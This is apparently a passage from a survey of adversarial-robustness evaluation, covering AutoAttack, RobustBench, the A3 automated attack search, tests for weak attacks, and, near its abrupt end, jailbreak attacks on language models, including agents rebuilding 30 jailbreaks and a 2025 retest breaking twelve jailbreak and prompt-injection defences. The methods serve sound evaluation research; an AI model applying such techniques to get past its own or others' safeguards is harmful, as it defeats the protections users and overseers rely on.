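Suppose a classifier with three classes gives the correct one a score of 10 and the others 8 and 4. The DLR loss is −2/6, or about −0.33. Multiplying all three scores by 100 changes neither the classifier's decision nor this loss, but it raises the probability of the correct class from 0.88 to so close to 1 that the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes. The choice of loss can decide the result of an evaluation. On one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy under APGD was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0% with a targeted form of DLR.

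AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that have survived so far:

- APGD with cross-entropy, once per image.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes that score highest.
- FAB, which follows gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random, keeps the changes that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

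Croce and Hein compared AutoAttack's results with the published figures for 49 classifiers with no random components. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining classifier, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a version of PGD that used far more computation, with 200 steps and 180 restarts. The robust accuracy of one defence for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero, while that of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. In nine tests of randomised defences, the drops ranged from 5.9 to 37.7 points.

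Nobody adapted AutoAttack to any of these defences, so many of the original tests had been weaker than a generic tool at its default settings. Croce and Hein recommend the suite as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

Some of AutoAttack's four attacks contribute much more than others. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) switched parts of AutoAttack on and off while attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three adversarially trained models, the two APGD attacks accounted for almost all the misclassifications. One of these models mislabelled 32.2% of images after both APGD attacks, and running all four left that figure unchanged while raising the average number of model evaluations per image from 1,440 to 6,683. On a fourth model, which relies on obfuscated gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. An evaluator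 who drops Square Attack to save time will therefore get much the same result on most leading models, but will overestimate the robustness of defences that obfuscate gradients.

Some researchers trim the suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a 2026 paper on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. Its robust accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than the official ones for the same models. The gap is small, but neighbouring models in the official ranking often differ by less.

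### RobustBench and the defences AutoAttack misjudges

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robustness. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model instead of relying on the designers' figures. AutoAttack is still the leaderboard's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

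The leaderboard does not accept every kind of defence. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier:

- Classifiers whose gradient is generally zero, for example because they round their inputs. Gradient-based attacks can't work on them without a substitute such as BPDA, and the right substitute varies from defence to defence.
- Classifiers with random components, which may label the same image differently on different runs and make gradient estimates noisy.
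- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image, because computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or expensive.

They argue that such defences often obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the classifier much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably across them. Excluding these defences makes the ranking more trustworthy, but it also means AutoAttack's good record there comes from a selected group of defences.

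Each entry carries two figures: robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. RobustBench ranks by the lower figure. Of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries under a cap of 8, only 16 have different values in the two columns, and only four differ by more than half a point. One of the four is k-Winners-Take-All. The other three add a component to a network that was already adversarially trained, as does a similar entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, which uses photographs in 100 classes:

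| Added component | Network alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse flattens small variations in a network's internal features. Its lower figures come from combining AutoAttack's own APGD with BPDA. The Stable Neural ODE adds a block that solves a differential equation, and the attack that lowered its score created adversarial examples on the original network and tried them on the defended one. In all four rows, the component improves measured robustness under AutoAttack but makes it slightly or clearly worse under the better attack. An error of two points is enough to reverse the conclusion about whether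 a defence helps. Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would also lead both leaderboards.

AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient-based attacks. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of k-Winners-Take-All. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had lowered that model's accuracy over 10 points further than the gradient-based attacks did, although an attacker with gradients should normally do better than one without. The full AutoAttack suite measured 18.50% robust accuracy, while the defence's designers had reported 52.4%. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one brought the figure down to 7.40%. The leaderboard marks k-Winners-Take-All and the Stable Neural ODE as potentially unreliable for this reason, but it doesn't mark the MeanSparse entries.

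AutoAttack is also a poor test of detectors, because none of its four attacks tries to avoid detection. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images under a cap of 8. It concludes that the attack is unrealistically strong, since a real system could easily reject these images. But this result doesn't show how a detector would fare against an attack designed for it, as Tramèr and colleagues had demonstrated with several detectors in 2020.

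### How A3 searches for an attack

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) observed in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* that hand-built attacks share many parts. They collected these parts into a search space with three components.

A3 can choose among eight attack algorithms, including PGD, AutoAttack's APGD, FAB and Square Attack, and natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. Each has adjustable settings, such as 20 to 200 steps for PGD. A3 can also repeat an attack from new starting points or average gradients over a defence's random choices. Yao and colleagues kept old, weak algorithms because a weak attack sometimes gets past a detector that a strong one would trigger.

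**Network changes.** A3 can remove a layer from the network if the layer's input and output have the same size. It can also apply BPDA, which substitutes another function for a layer when computing gradients. The substitute is either a function that passes the gradient through unchanged or one of two small networks that A3 trains to imitate the layer. A3 looks for adversarial examples on the altered network but counts only those that also fool the original. On thermometer encoding, APGD left 18.5% robust accuracy with the pass-through function and 3.7% with the larger imitation network.

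**Loss.** The search space has five basic losses, including cross-entropy and DLR. A3 can use them to push an image toward a particular wrong class, away from the correct one, or both, and can compute most of them from either raw scores or probabilities. One of the five makes the image's scores resemble those of a natural image from another class, which is how Tramèr and colleagues beat the Odds detector.

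The number of combinations is far too large to test one by one on 10,000 images. A3 narrows them down as follows:

1. Try each network change with APGD and keep the version of the network that is easiest to attack.
2. Draw 100 test images at random and try 64 attack configurations on them. A statistical model called a tree of Parzen estimators learns from each result which settings tend to do well, and proposes the next configuration.
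3. Keep the best 16 configurations and test them on 200 images. Keep the best four of those, test them on 400 images, and choose the winner. This procedure is called successive halving.
4. Add the winner to the sequence of attacks, set aside the images it breaks, and return to step 2 with the images that remain. Stop after three attacks.

One round takes 64 × 100 + 16 × 200 + 4 × 400 = 11,200 attacks on single images. Testing all 64 configurations on the full test set would take 640,000 attacks. The shorter search relies on the configurations that do best on 100 images also being among the best on 10,000, which seems to hold fairly well. When Yao and colleagues started with only 50 images, average robust accuracy across eight models rose from 9.96% to 10.12%.

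The search is greedy, because each round looks for the attack that breaks the most remaining images and never changes an earlier choice. It can therefore miss a set of three attacks that would do better together. A3 also limits how long each attack can run on each image, and Yao and colleagues normally set this limit between half a second and three seconds. A configuration that exceeds the limit gets the worst possible score, however many images it might have broken.

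Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) had already automated part of this work in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*. They used a genetic algorithm to search for sequences drawn from 32 basic attacks, favouring sequences that were both strong and simple. Each attack in a sequence starts from the altered image the previous one produced, whereas A3's attacks run independently. Mao and colleagues report that their method beat ten leading attacks on 11 defences and ran six times faster than AutoAttack. Yao and colleagues note that this search concentrated on adversarially trained models, where it improved on AutoAttack by at most one point. It also did not search over network changes, and it covered a narrower range of losses than A3.

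### Results on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models in three groups: nine varied defences under a cap of 4, five leading RobustBench models under a cap of about 8, and another ten varied defences under a cap of about 8. They strengthened AutoAttack by adding BPDA, without which its gradient-based attacks would have failed on defences with no usable gradient. For randomised defences, they used the version of AutoAttack designed for them.

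The table shows some of the results. Times are in minutes on a single graphics processor, and A3's times include the search and the final attack on the full test set.

| Defence | AutoAttack | A3 | AutoAttack time | A3 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading RobustBench models | 57.14–62.80% | 57.16–62.79% | 604–818 | 826–1,120 |
| Random rotation of the image, added to one of those models | 49.53% | 41.99% | 255 | 1,362 |
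| k-Winners-Take-All, ordinary training, cap of 4 | 19.82% | 11.11% | 49 | 211 |
| Image compression and a layer that distorts the output | 15.27% | 5.24% | 261 | 825 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 6.25% | 3.07% | 110 | 558 |
| Confidence-based detector, three attacks | 77.64% | 39.54% | 101 | 404 |
| Confidence-based detector, eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% | 101 | 864 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarial training, cap of 4, limit of 1 second | 64.91% | 63.56% | 157 | 279 |
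| Same model, limit of 30 seconds | 64.91% | 17.70% | 157 | 3,828 |

On ten of the 24 models, A3 found adversarial examples for more of the images than AutoAttack, by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points. The two largest gains needed a bigger budget than the rest of the comparison. With the standard budget throughout, A3 gained at least three points on nine models, and its largest gain was 38.1 points. On the other 14 models, Yao and colleagues report that A3's attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack and typically ran twice as fast, not counting the time spent searching for them. On all five RobustBench models, searching for an attack and then running it took longer than running AutoAttack. An evaluator would save time only by reusing the attack, for instance on later versions of the same model.

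A3 changed the results for those five models by less than 0.1 points. Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not the steps it applies to an image, so A3 has no extra layer to remove or replace, and the gradient already gives a useful direction. In all five searches, A3 first chose a version of APGD, which AutoAttack already includes. That left so little for the second and third attacks to find that A3 sometimes chose weak ones, because nothing else in the search space did noticeably better.

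Both programs depend heavily on APGD and could miss the same adversarial examples, so their agreement doesn't prove that the figures are accurate. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the small gains partly reflect the limits of their search space. The leaderboard adds some evidence that the figures are accurate, since outside researchers can submit stronger attacks. Those attacks have lowered AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 figures by at most 0.13 points for entries that change only how a network is trained. However, most of the attacks RobustBench lists for these entries are closely related to PGD.

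A3's advantage over AutoAttack was much larger where a defence had added something that obstructs the usual attacks. One defence compresses each image and puts a layer called a reverse sigmoid on the output to make the gradient misleading. Yao and colleagues added both to a network that has 5.16% robust accuracy without them. AutoAttack measured 15.27% for the combination. A3 removed both components from the network it used for its attack and measured 5.24%, so almost all of the apparent 10-point improvement came from AutoAttack's difficulty in attacking the defence. For random rotation, A3 used different losses and more compute-intensive settings, and its final attack took 462 minutes, compared with 255 for AutoAttack.

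### A detector that rejects uncertain answers

The two programs differed most on a detector that Stutz, Hein and Schiele published in 2020. They train a classifier to become less confident as an image moves away from natural photographs, and reject any image on which its confidence is too low. An attacker therefore has to make the classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Yao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the detector accepts the image.

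| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 77.64% |
| A3, sequence of three attacks | 39.54% |
| Designers' own adaptive attack | 36.9% |
| Designers' adaptive attack with black-box attacks | 31.6% |
| A3, sequence of eight attacks | 26.87% |

AutoAttack is poorly suited to this defence. FAB, for example, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the resulting image is usually close to the boundary between two classes, where confidence is low. The designers wrote a version of PGD that aims for high confidence in a wrong class. It also backtracks, undoing steps that fail to improve the loss. This attack cut the measured accuracy by more than half.

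A3's attacks had no information about the detector. The detector affected only the score, because A3 got no credit for images the detector rejected. A3's first three attacks were two versions of Square Attack and one of APGD. The APGD loss widened the gap between the probabilities of a wrong class and the correct one. The designers' attack does something similar, and the designers had also found that black-box attacks broke images their main attack missed. A3's search space did not include backtracking, which may explain why these three attacks fell short of the designers' result.

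Adding five attacks brought A3's estimate of robust accuracy below the designers' best figure, but the search time rose from 296 to 659 minutes and the final attack's running time from 108 to 205. The comparison therefore shows that a longer sequence of standard attacks can make up for a missing technique, but not that A3 would beat the designers in the same amount of time. The designers' evaluation was also much better than most in the previous section. A3 with eight attacks lowered their figure by less than five points, while a reader who relied on AutoAttack would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 50 points.

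### The time limit and k-Winners-Take-All

On k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, the result depended on the search's time limit per image. With a limit of one second, A3 searched for 179 minutes, ran its attacks for 100 minutes and measured 63.56% robust accuracy, slightly below AutoAttack's 64.91%. With a limit of 30 seconds, the search took 1,548 minutes (about 26 hours), the final attack took 2,280 minutes (38 hours), and robust accuracy fell to 17.70%. The model, the cap and the list of possible attacks were the same in both runs.

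The extra time helped by allowing A3 to use a different algorithm, not by making the same attack stronger. In the shorter run, A3 selected three versions of APGD, which follow gradients that are misleading on this defence. In the longer run, it selected a single NES attack. NES needs hundreds or thousands of model evaluations at each step, so a short time limit rules it out before A3 can find that it works.

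This result is also relevant to an uncertainty about the 2020 attack on k-Winners-Take-All, for which Tramèr and colleagues published two different formulas. Yao and colleagues describe that attack as NES, and their own run confirms that an attack using only the model's outputs can seriously damage the defence.

A person who had read about the defence could have guessed that gradients would be misleading and that a slow attack using only the model's outputs was worth running. A3 could not make that judgement. The A3 paper lists as a limitation that the search does not model how long attacks take, so including slow attacks can make the search impractically slow even if a fast one would have worked.

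### Where the hand-built attacks stayed ahead

Yao and colleagues made two further comparisons with attacks that people had designed, and A3 came close in both without matching them.

For k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training under a cap of 8, A3's developers removed NES, the most suitable algorithm, from the search space to test whether A3 could find another effective attack. A3 still performed well. It chose three versions of Square Attack, which reduced robust accuracy to 2.31%, compared with 5.40% under AutoAttack and 0.16% under the hand-built attack.

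The other comparison was on the detector Turning a Weakness into a Strength, whose accuracy Tramèr and colleagues had reduced to 0% by blending adversarial images with the originals. A3 had no blending step and measured 3.07%, mainly using PGD with a weak loss that only lowers the correct class's score. The weak loss helped because it did not push images so far into the wrong class that the detector flagged them. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Yao and colleagues list this defence under a cap of 8, while Tramèr and colleagues attacked it under a cap of 25.5. Given its tighter cap, A3 may have come closer to the hand-built attack than the three-point gap suggests.

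### How much comes from tuning alone

To isolate the effect of settings, Yao and colleagues restricted A3 to four older attacks with their original losses. They compared the best result from the four at a software library's default settings with the best A3 found by tuning them. Over the nine models under a cap of 4, tuning lowered robust accuracy by an average of 5.5 points. On one ensemble defence, PGD produced both results, and tuning lowered robust accuracy from 35.0% to 17.3%. The tuned attacks typically took steps about four times as large as the default and ran for more than 60 steps instead of 40.

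The gain from tuning varied widely. It was zero on one model and 0.1 points on the standard adversarially trained network, so default settings work less well against some defences than others.

Similar results have appeared outside image classification. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) studies attackers that learn to disrupt reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. It tests six defences against 432 settings of one attack and finds that the settings that work best against one defence often fail against others. Earlier papers in that field tried fewer settings, such as 30, 50 or 216, and often did not report which ones.

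An evaluator therefore can't tune an attack once and reuse the settings everywhere, but past results may give the search a better start. *WMAttack* (2026) applies this idea to agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. It begins with configurations that worked on similar tasks and then adjusts them as results come in. Yao and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2021, because A3 starts from scratch on every model.

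### What A3 automates and what experts still supply

A3 automates the trial and error of combining known techniques. Its performance seems to depend more on the collection of techniques than on the search method. Removing most of the loss options weakened its attacks by about three points on average, while replacing the statistical model with random choices weakened them by 1.3 points. The search can also handle a larger collection. Yao and colleagues quadrupled the search space by adding useless attacks and losses, and A3 recovered its earlier performance when they raised the number of trials from 64 to 96.

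This partly answers the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The RobustBench website similarly describes adaptive evaluations as "very time-consuming" and impossible to standardise by definition. The search for an attack can be standardised, however, because A3 follows one fixed procedure and still produces a different attack for each defence. A3 also beat AutoAttack by wide margins on the kinds of defence that people had thought needed hand-tuned attacks.

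But people had already done much of the creative work. They had invented BPDA, the method of averaging over random choices, and the various losses, and A3's developers chose which of these to include after studying earlier attacks. The program can't add a technique that is missing from its list, such as blending two images. People also have to define success, for example by not counting images that a detector rejects, and set a time limit that doesn't exclude the right algorithm.

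A3 also has less information than a specialist would. It can examine and run the defended network, but it has neither the training data nor the training method, and it doesn't use the paper for clues about why existing attacks fail. The comparison can't show how many hours of expert work A3 saves, because Yao and colleagues measured only computer time and Tramèr and colleagues recorded no hours for their attacks. In 2021, Yao and colleagues thought full automation could not invent truly new attacks. AI agents can now write new attack algorithms, which casts doubt on that judgement.

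## Tests that show when an attack is too weak

When an attack leaves a classifier with 60% robust accuracy, the figure alone cannot tell the evaluator whether the surviving images are safe or the attack missed the changes that would break them. For some years, the usual way to decide was to look for symptoms of a failing attack. Athalye and colleagues listed five in 2018:

- One large step works better than many small ones.
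- An attack that sees only outputs beats one that uses gradients.
- An attack with no cap on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples.
- A larger cap doesn't raise the success rate.

They warned that the list might be incomplete, but designers of randomised defences began to treat the absence of all five symptoms as proof of a sound test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample. Parametric noise injection, a defence that passes the checklist, adds random noise inside a network in amounts the network learns during adversarial training. Under a cap of 4 on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, robust accuracy against ordinary PGD was 60.60% with the noise and 50.94% without it. When PGD averaged 25 gradients at each step, the figure with noise fell to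 44.50%, which showed that the noise had made the network slightly easier to attack.

### Planting an adversarial example

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more direct check, the binarisation test. The evaluator alters the defended classifier so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist within the cap, then runs the original attack on the altered version. If the attack fails there, its failure on the real classifier is not evidence of robustness.

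In most classifiers, a long series of layers turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear layer turns the features into class scores. The test keeps the long series, $f^{*}$, and replaces the final layer. For each test image $x_c$, the procedure is:

1. Draw 999 random images around $x_c$ that stay a little inside the cap. With $x_c$ itself, these are the inner points.
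2. Draw one image $x_b$ exactly at the cap by raising or lowering every pixel value by the full amount. The attacker may use this image, because it doesn't exceed the cap.
3. Compute the features of all these images and train a new linear layer $g$ to put the inner points in class 0 and $x_b$ in class 1. If $g$ can't separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
4. Rescale $g$ so that its scores cover the same range as the original classifier's, since unusually large or small scores can upset an attack. Then move its decision boundary very close to $x_b$, which leaves few other images in class 1.
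5. Run the original attack from $x_c$ and record whether it finds an image within the cap that falls in class 1.
6. As a control, try a few hundred random images within the cap.

The altered classifier $h$ therefore has a known solution:

$$h=g\circ f^{*},\qquad h(x_c)=0,\qquad h(x_b)=1,\qquad \lVert x_b-x_c\rVert_\infty=\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the cap and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The attack's score is the share of test images on which it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the pass mark at 0.95.

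The control is needed because the planted problem can be too easy. If random guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, a high score is weak evidence that the attack is strong. The problem can also be too hard, in which case even a sound attack might fail. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack scores almost perfectly, then comparing that score with the control's. If no version gives a near-perfect score, the attack fails the test.

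An experiment on one defence tested whether the score follows an attack's real strength. Ordinary PGD had left this defence with 32.32% robust accuracy, APGD with 8.16% and FAB with 0.71%. Moving the decision boundary closer to the planted image lowered the scores of PGD and APGD, while FAB's stayed at 1.

Detectors need two tests because an attack must both fool the classifier and avoid rejection. The regular test plants an image that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector may still pass, since a detector built for another task might reject almost nothing in this test. The inverted test therefore plants an image that the detector rejects, and the attack must find a rejected image. Only an attack that accounts for the detector should pass both tests.

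### Eleven of thirteen flawed evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, six of which Tramèr and colleagues had also attacked in 2020. Eleven evaluations failed the test. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and the low scores led Zimmermann and colleagues to break the other two.

One of these two, a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, scored 0.04. Its evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack, so the network being attacked kept changing. Freezing the statistics and running PGD for 75 steps instead of 20 raised the score to 1.0 and cut robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues, whose attack did not account for the detector and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack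 that also matched the features of a natural image scored 0.99, and robust accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

The two flawed evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. EMPIR's evaluation used a working attack but gave it the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one. If the classifier already got an image wrong, the attack could correct the mistake. The planted classifier labels every starting image correctly, so using the predicted label makes no difference in the test. For the other defence, random guessing solved more than 75% of the planted problems, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't lower that figure.

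The test detected eleven of the 13 evaluations, but all 13 were flawed, so this result doesn't show how often it would reject a sound evaluation. The attacks that later broke the 13 defences give some idea, because four of them also failed the test. At least one of these failures, by the attack on mixup inference, was probably not a false alarm, because Tramèr and colleagues had stopped that attack early and expected it to improve with more computation.

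The experiments took about 2,500 GPU hours. The test works with any type of attack, but the evaluator must adapt it to classifiers without a linear final layer, which may be impossible for some designs. Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing as a necessary condition. An attack can find the planted image and still miss adversarial examples in the original classifier, whose decision boundaries are different.

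### Six failures and their repairs

A low binarisation score doesn't show what is wrong with the attack. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause in the attack's own run. They described six ways gradient-based attacks fail, with a measurable sign and a fix for each.

| Failure | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
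| The gradient is unstable | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points very near the image | Average over random changes (EOT) |
| The code returns its last image instead of its best | The last image fails, but an earlier one in the same run succeeded | Keep the best image |
| The attack stops too soon | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
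| The attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | Attack a closer copy, with a loss that covers the whole defence |
| The attack gets stuck far from any wrong label | It fails even with no cap | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks for missing and unstable gradients on a few images before the main run, since either problem would make that run useless. The next three signs come from the main run. If the attack is still failing after that, the evaluator does the check without a cap. Pintor and colleagues automated all the measurements but say the last two repairs are hard to automate, because someone has to work out which loss suits the defence.

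They repeated the original tests of seven defences on 100 images each, then repaired the attacks. For comparison, they ran APGD with two losses. The table gives robust accuracy, using the lower of the two results for APGD.

| Defence | Main signs in the original test | Original | APGD | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (handwritten digits) | No gradient | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable gradient; best image lost | 67% | 28% | 9% |
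| Random input transformations | Unstable gradient; best image lost; stopped too soon | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Stopped too soon | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector only) | Stopped too soon; stuck | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Image compression with a reverse sigmoid | No gradient; part of the defence ignored | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Stopped too soon; stuck | 75% | 2% | 3% |

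Nobody had broken the last of these defences before. The controls were an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, which had robust accuracies of 0% and 48% under PGD. The attack triggered none of the six indicators on either network, so a high robust accuracy doesn't trigger them by itself.

After the repairs, the attack on k-Winners-Take-All still showed signs of stopping too soon and of getting stuck. Pintor and colleagues took this to mean that a better attack could lower the 9% robust accuracy further. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced it to below 0.2%.

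The warning about getting stuck is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six recent defences, and in every case it failed on some images even with no cap. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. They were right about the confidence-based detector by Stutz and colleagues, where the attack failed on all ten images checked. Yao and colleagues had already shown that AutoAttack greatly overestimated that detector's robust accuracy. The other five defences are RobustBench models that differ from ordinary networks mainly in their training. Outside researchers have barely lowered AutoAttack's figures for models of that kind, so the warning may have been a false alarm for these five.

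A stronger attack may still exist even if none of the six signs appears. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't prove that a program has none.

### One attack in different software libraries

Losing the best image is a programming mistake that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. When they repeated the original test of k-Winners-Take-All, the attack found an adversarial example for 23% of the images and then discarded it. The share was 33% for random input transformations. The evaluator would have counted all these images as robust.

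*AttackBench* compares libraries more systematically. Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks from six libraries and the attacks' original code. They ran all 102 at default settings on five CIFAR-10 models, and a selection of 35 on four ImageNet models. (They report 815 experiments, but the counts they list add up to 650.) Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image.

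Their measure, called optimality, covers all sizes of cap at once. Let $\rho_a(\epsilon)$ be the robust accuracy that attack $a$ leaves under a cap of $\epsilon$. A stronger attack pushes this curve down sooner, so the area under it is smaller. For the best possible result, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found for each image and treat these as the work of one imaginary attack, $a^{*}$. If $\epsilon_0$ is the cap at which $a^{*}$ has broken every image, optimality is

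$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0-A_{a^{*}}},\qquad A_a=\int_0^{\epsilon_0}\rho_a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the accuracy without an attack. An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 1, and one that breaks nothing by $\epsilon_0$ scores 0.

For example, if the smallest known successful changes to two images are 2 and 4, then $\epsilon_0=4$ and $A_{a^{*}}=3$. An attack that needs changes of 3 and 4 has an area of 3.5 and scores (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 3), or 50%. Because the score depends on the attacks in the comparison, a smaller change that all of them miss doesn't lower any of their scores.

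Implementations of the same attack often scored very differently. On ImageNet, with a cap on the change to each pixel, APGD scored 97% in the library AdvLib and 39.1% in its inventors' code. With a cap on the overall size of the change, the scores were 95.9% and 36.2%. AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the inventors' code used cross-entropy.

The earlier gap of about 65 points on CIFAR-10 was between the inventors' code and ART's version, with a cap on the sum of all pixel changes. Cinà and colleagues trace it to the number of random starts. The original used one and ART used five, and the extra starts used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller caps. An evaluator who tests a single cap with no limit on computation might therefore see a smaller difference. The inventors' score also comes from a variant of APGD written for this kind of cap, so the two programs differ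 in more than their settings.

Some faults depend on how the user runs the code. When Torchattacks processed images in batches, its APGD made one pass per image and computed no gradients. It succeeded on 5.2% of images against the undefended CIFAR-10 model, probably just the ones that the model misclassifies without an attack. When it processed one image at a time, the same implementation was among the best attacks, with an optimality of about 98.5%.

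An attack with a good average score can also do badly against a particular defence. With a cap on each pixel's change, the original FAB code scored 98.1% on the confidence-based detector's network, which *AttackBench* runs without rejecting any images, but only 0.8% on k-Winners-Take-All.

### A new defence and a faulty attack

In 2024, researchers applied the binarisation test to "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that seemed unusually promising. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes a prediction from each of several layers of the network, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. The defence did well against AutoAttack. When its designers attacked a blank image without limiting the size of the changes, the result looked like the target class, with cat-like features for "cat". Many robust models behave this way, so this appeared to be independent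 evidence of robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the original attack solved only 60% of the planted problems. They then built a better one from known techniques and measured robust accuracy on 100 images under a cap of 8:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
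| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that replaces CrossMax with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with a different loss and more computation | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues' own first attack had the opposite problem and made the defence look weaker than it was. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the limit on changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program that shares no code with the attack. Tests for weak attacks can't replace this check, because an attack that breaks the rules looks strong.

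### Known solutions for language models

Planting a solution is harder with text, because nobody can be sure how a small random change to a sentence will affect the model. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) solves this by brute force. The paper takes opening passages from Wikipedia and places up to a million short token sequences in front of each. It records which token the model produces next and keeps the cases where a sequence leads to a very rare token, with a probability of about one in a million. An attack must then find any sequence of the same length that produces the rare token. Since the search has already found one, an attack that fails is too weak.

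Two gradient-guided text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, had succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic output. The planted problems were meant to help explain why. On these problems, which used the small 2019 model GPT-2, ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to change, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The low success rates against Vicuna were therefore poor evidence that it was robust. Attacks through images supported this conclusion. PGD with no cap on its changes to the image produced toxic output in every attempt on a system that fed images into Vicuna, although an attacker who controls every pixel has much more freedom than one who changes 30 tokens. Stronger text attacks have appeared since, including those that Nasr and colleagues used in 2025.

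Unlike the binarisation test, this test does not run the attack on the defended model, because brute force was feasible only on GPT-2. Failure on such an easy target is informative, but an attack that solved every problem might still be unsuited to a larger, defended model.

More recent work on language models has checked whether the attack code matches the published method. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents rebuilt 30 jailbreak attacks from the papers describing them, using the original code as a guide for 22. One agent planned each program and another wrote it. A third compared the program with the plan line by line, because small departures from an attack's wording or control flow can change its success rate even when the program runs without errors.

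Each attack took 28 minutes to rebuild on average. Under settings matched to the papers, success rates ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it, with a typical gap of 5.7 points in either direction. The average difference was only +0.26 points, partly because Fang and colleagues had another agent look for the cause and repair the code when an attack fell more than 10 points short. They did not do the same for attacks that exceeded the published figure.

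## Twelve language-model defences retested in 2025

In 2025, Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and eleven other researchers extended the 2020 study's approach from image classifiers to language models. They attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

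The twelve defences fall into four groups:

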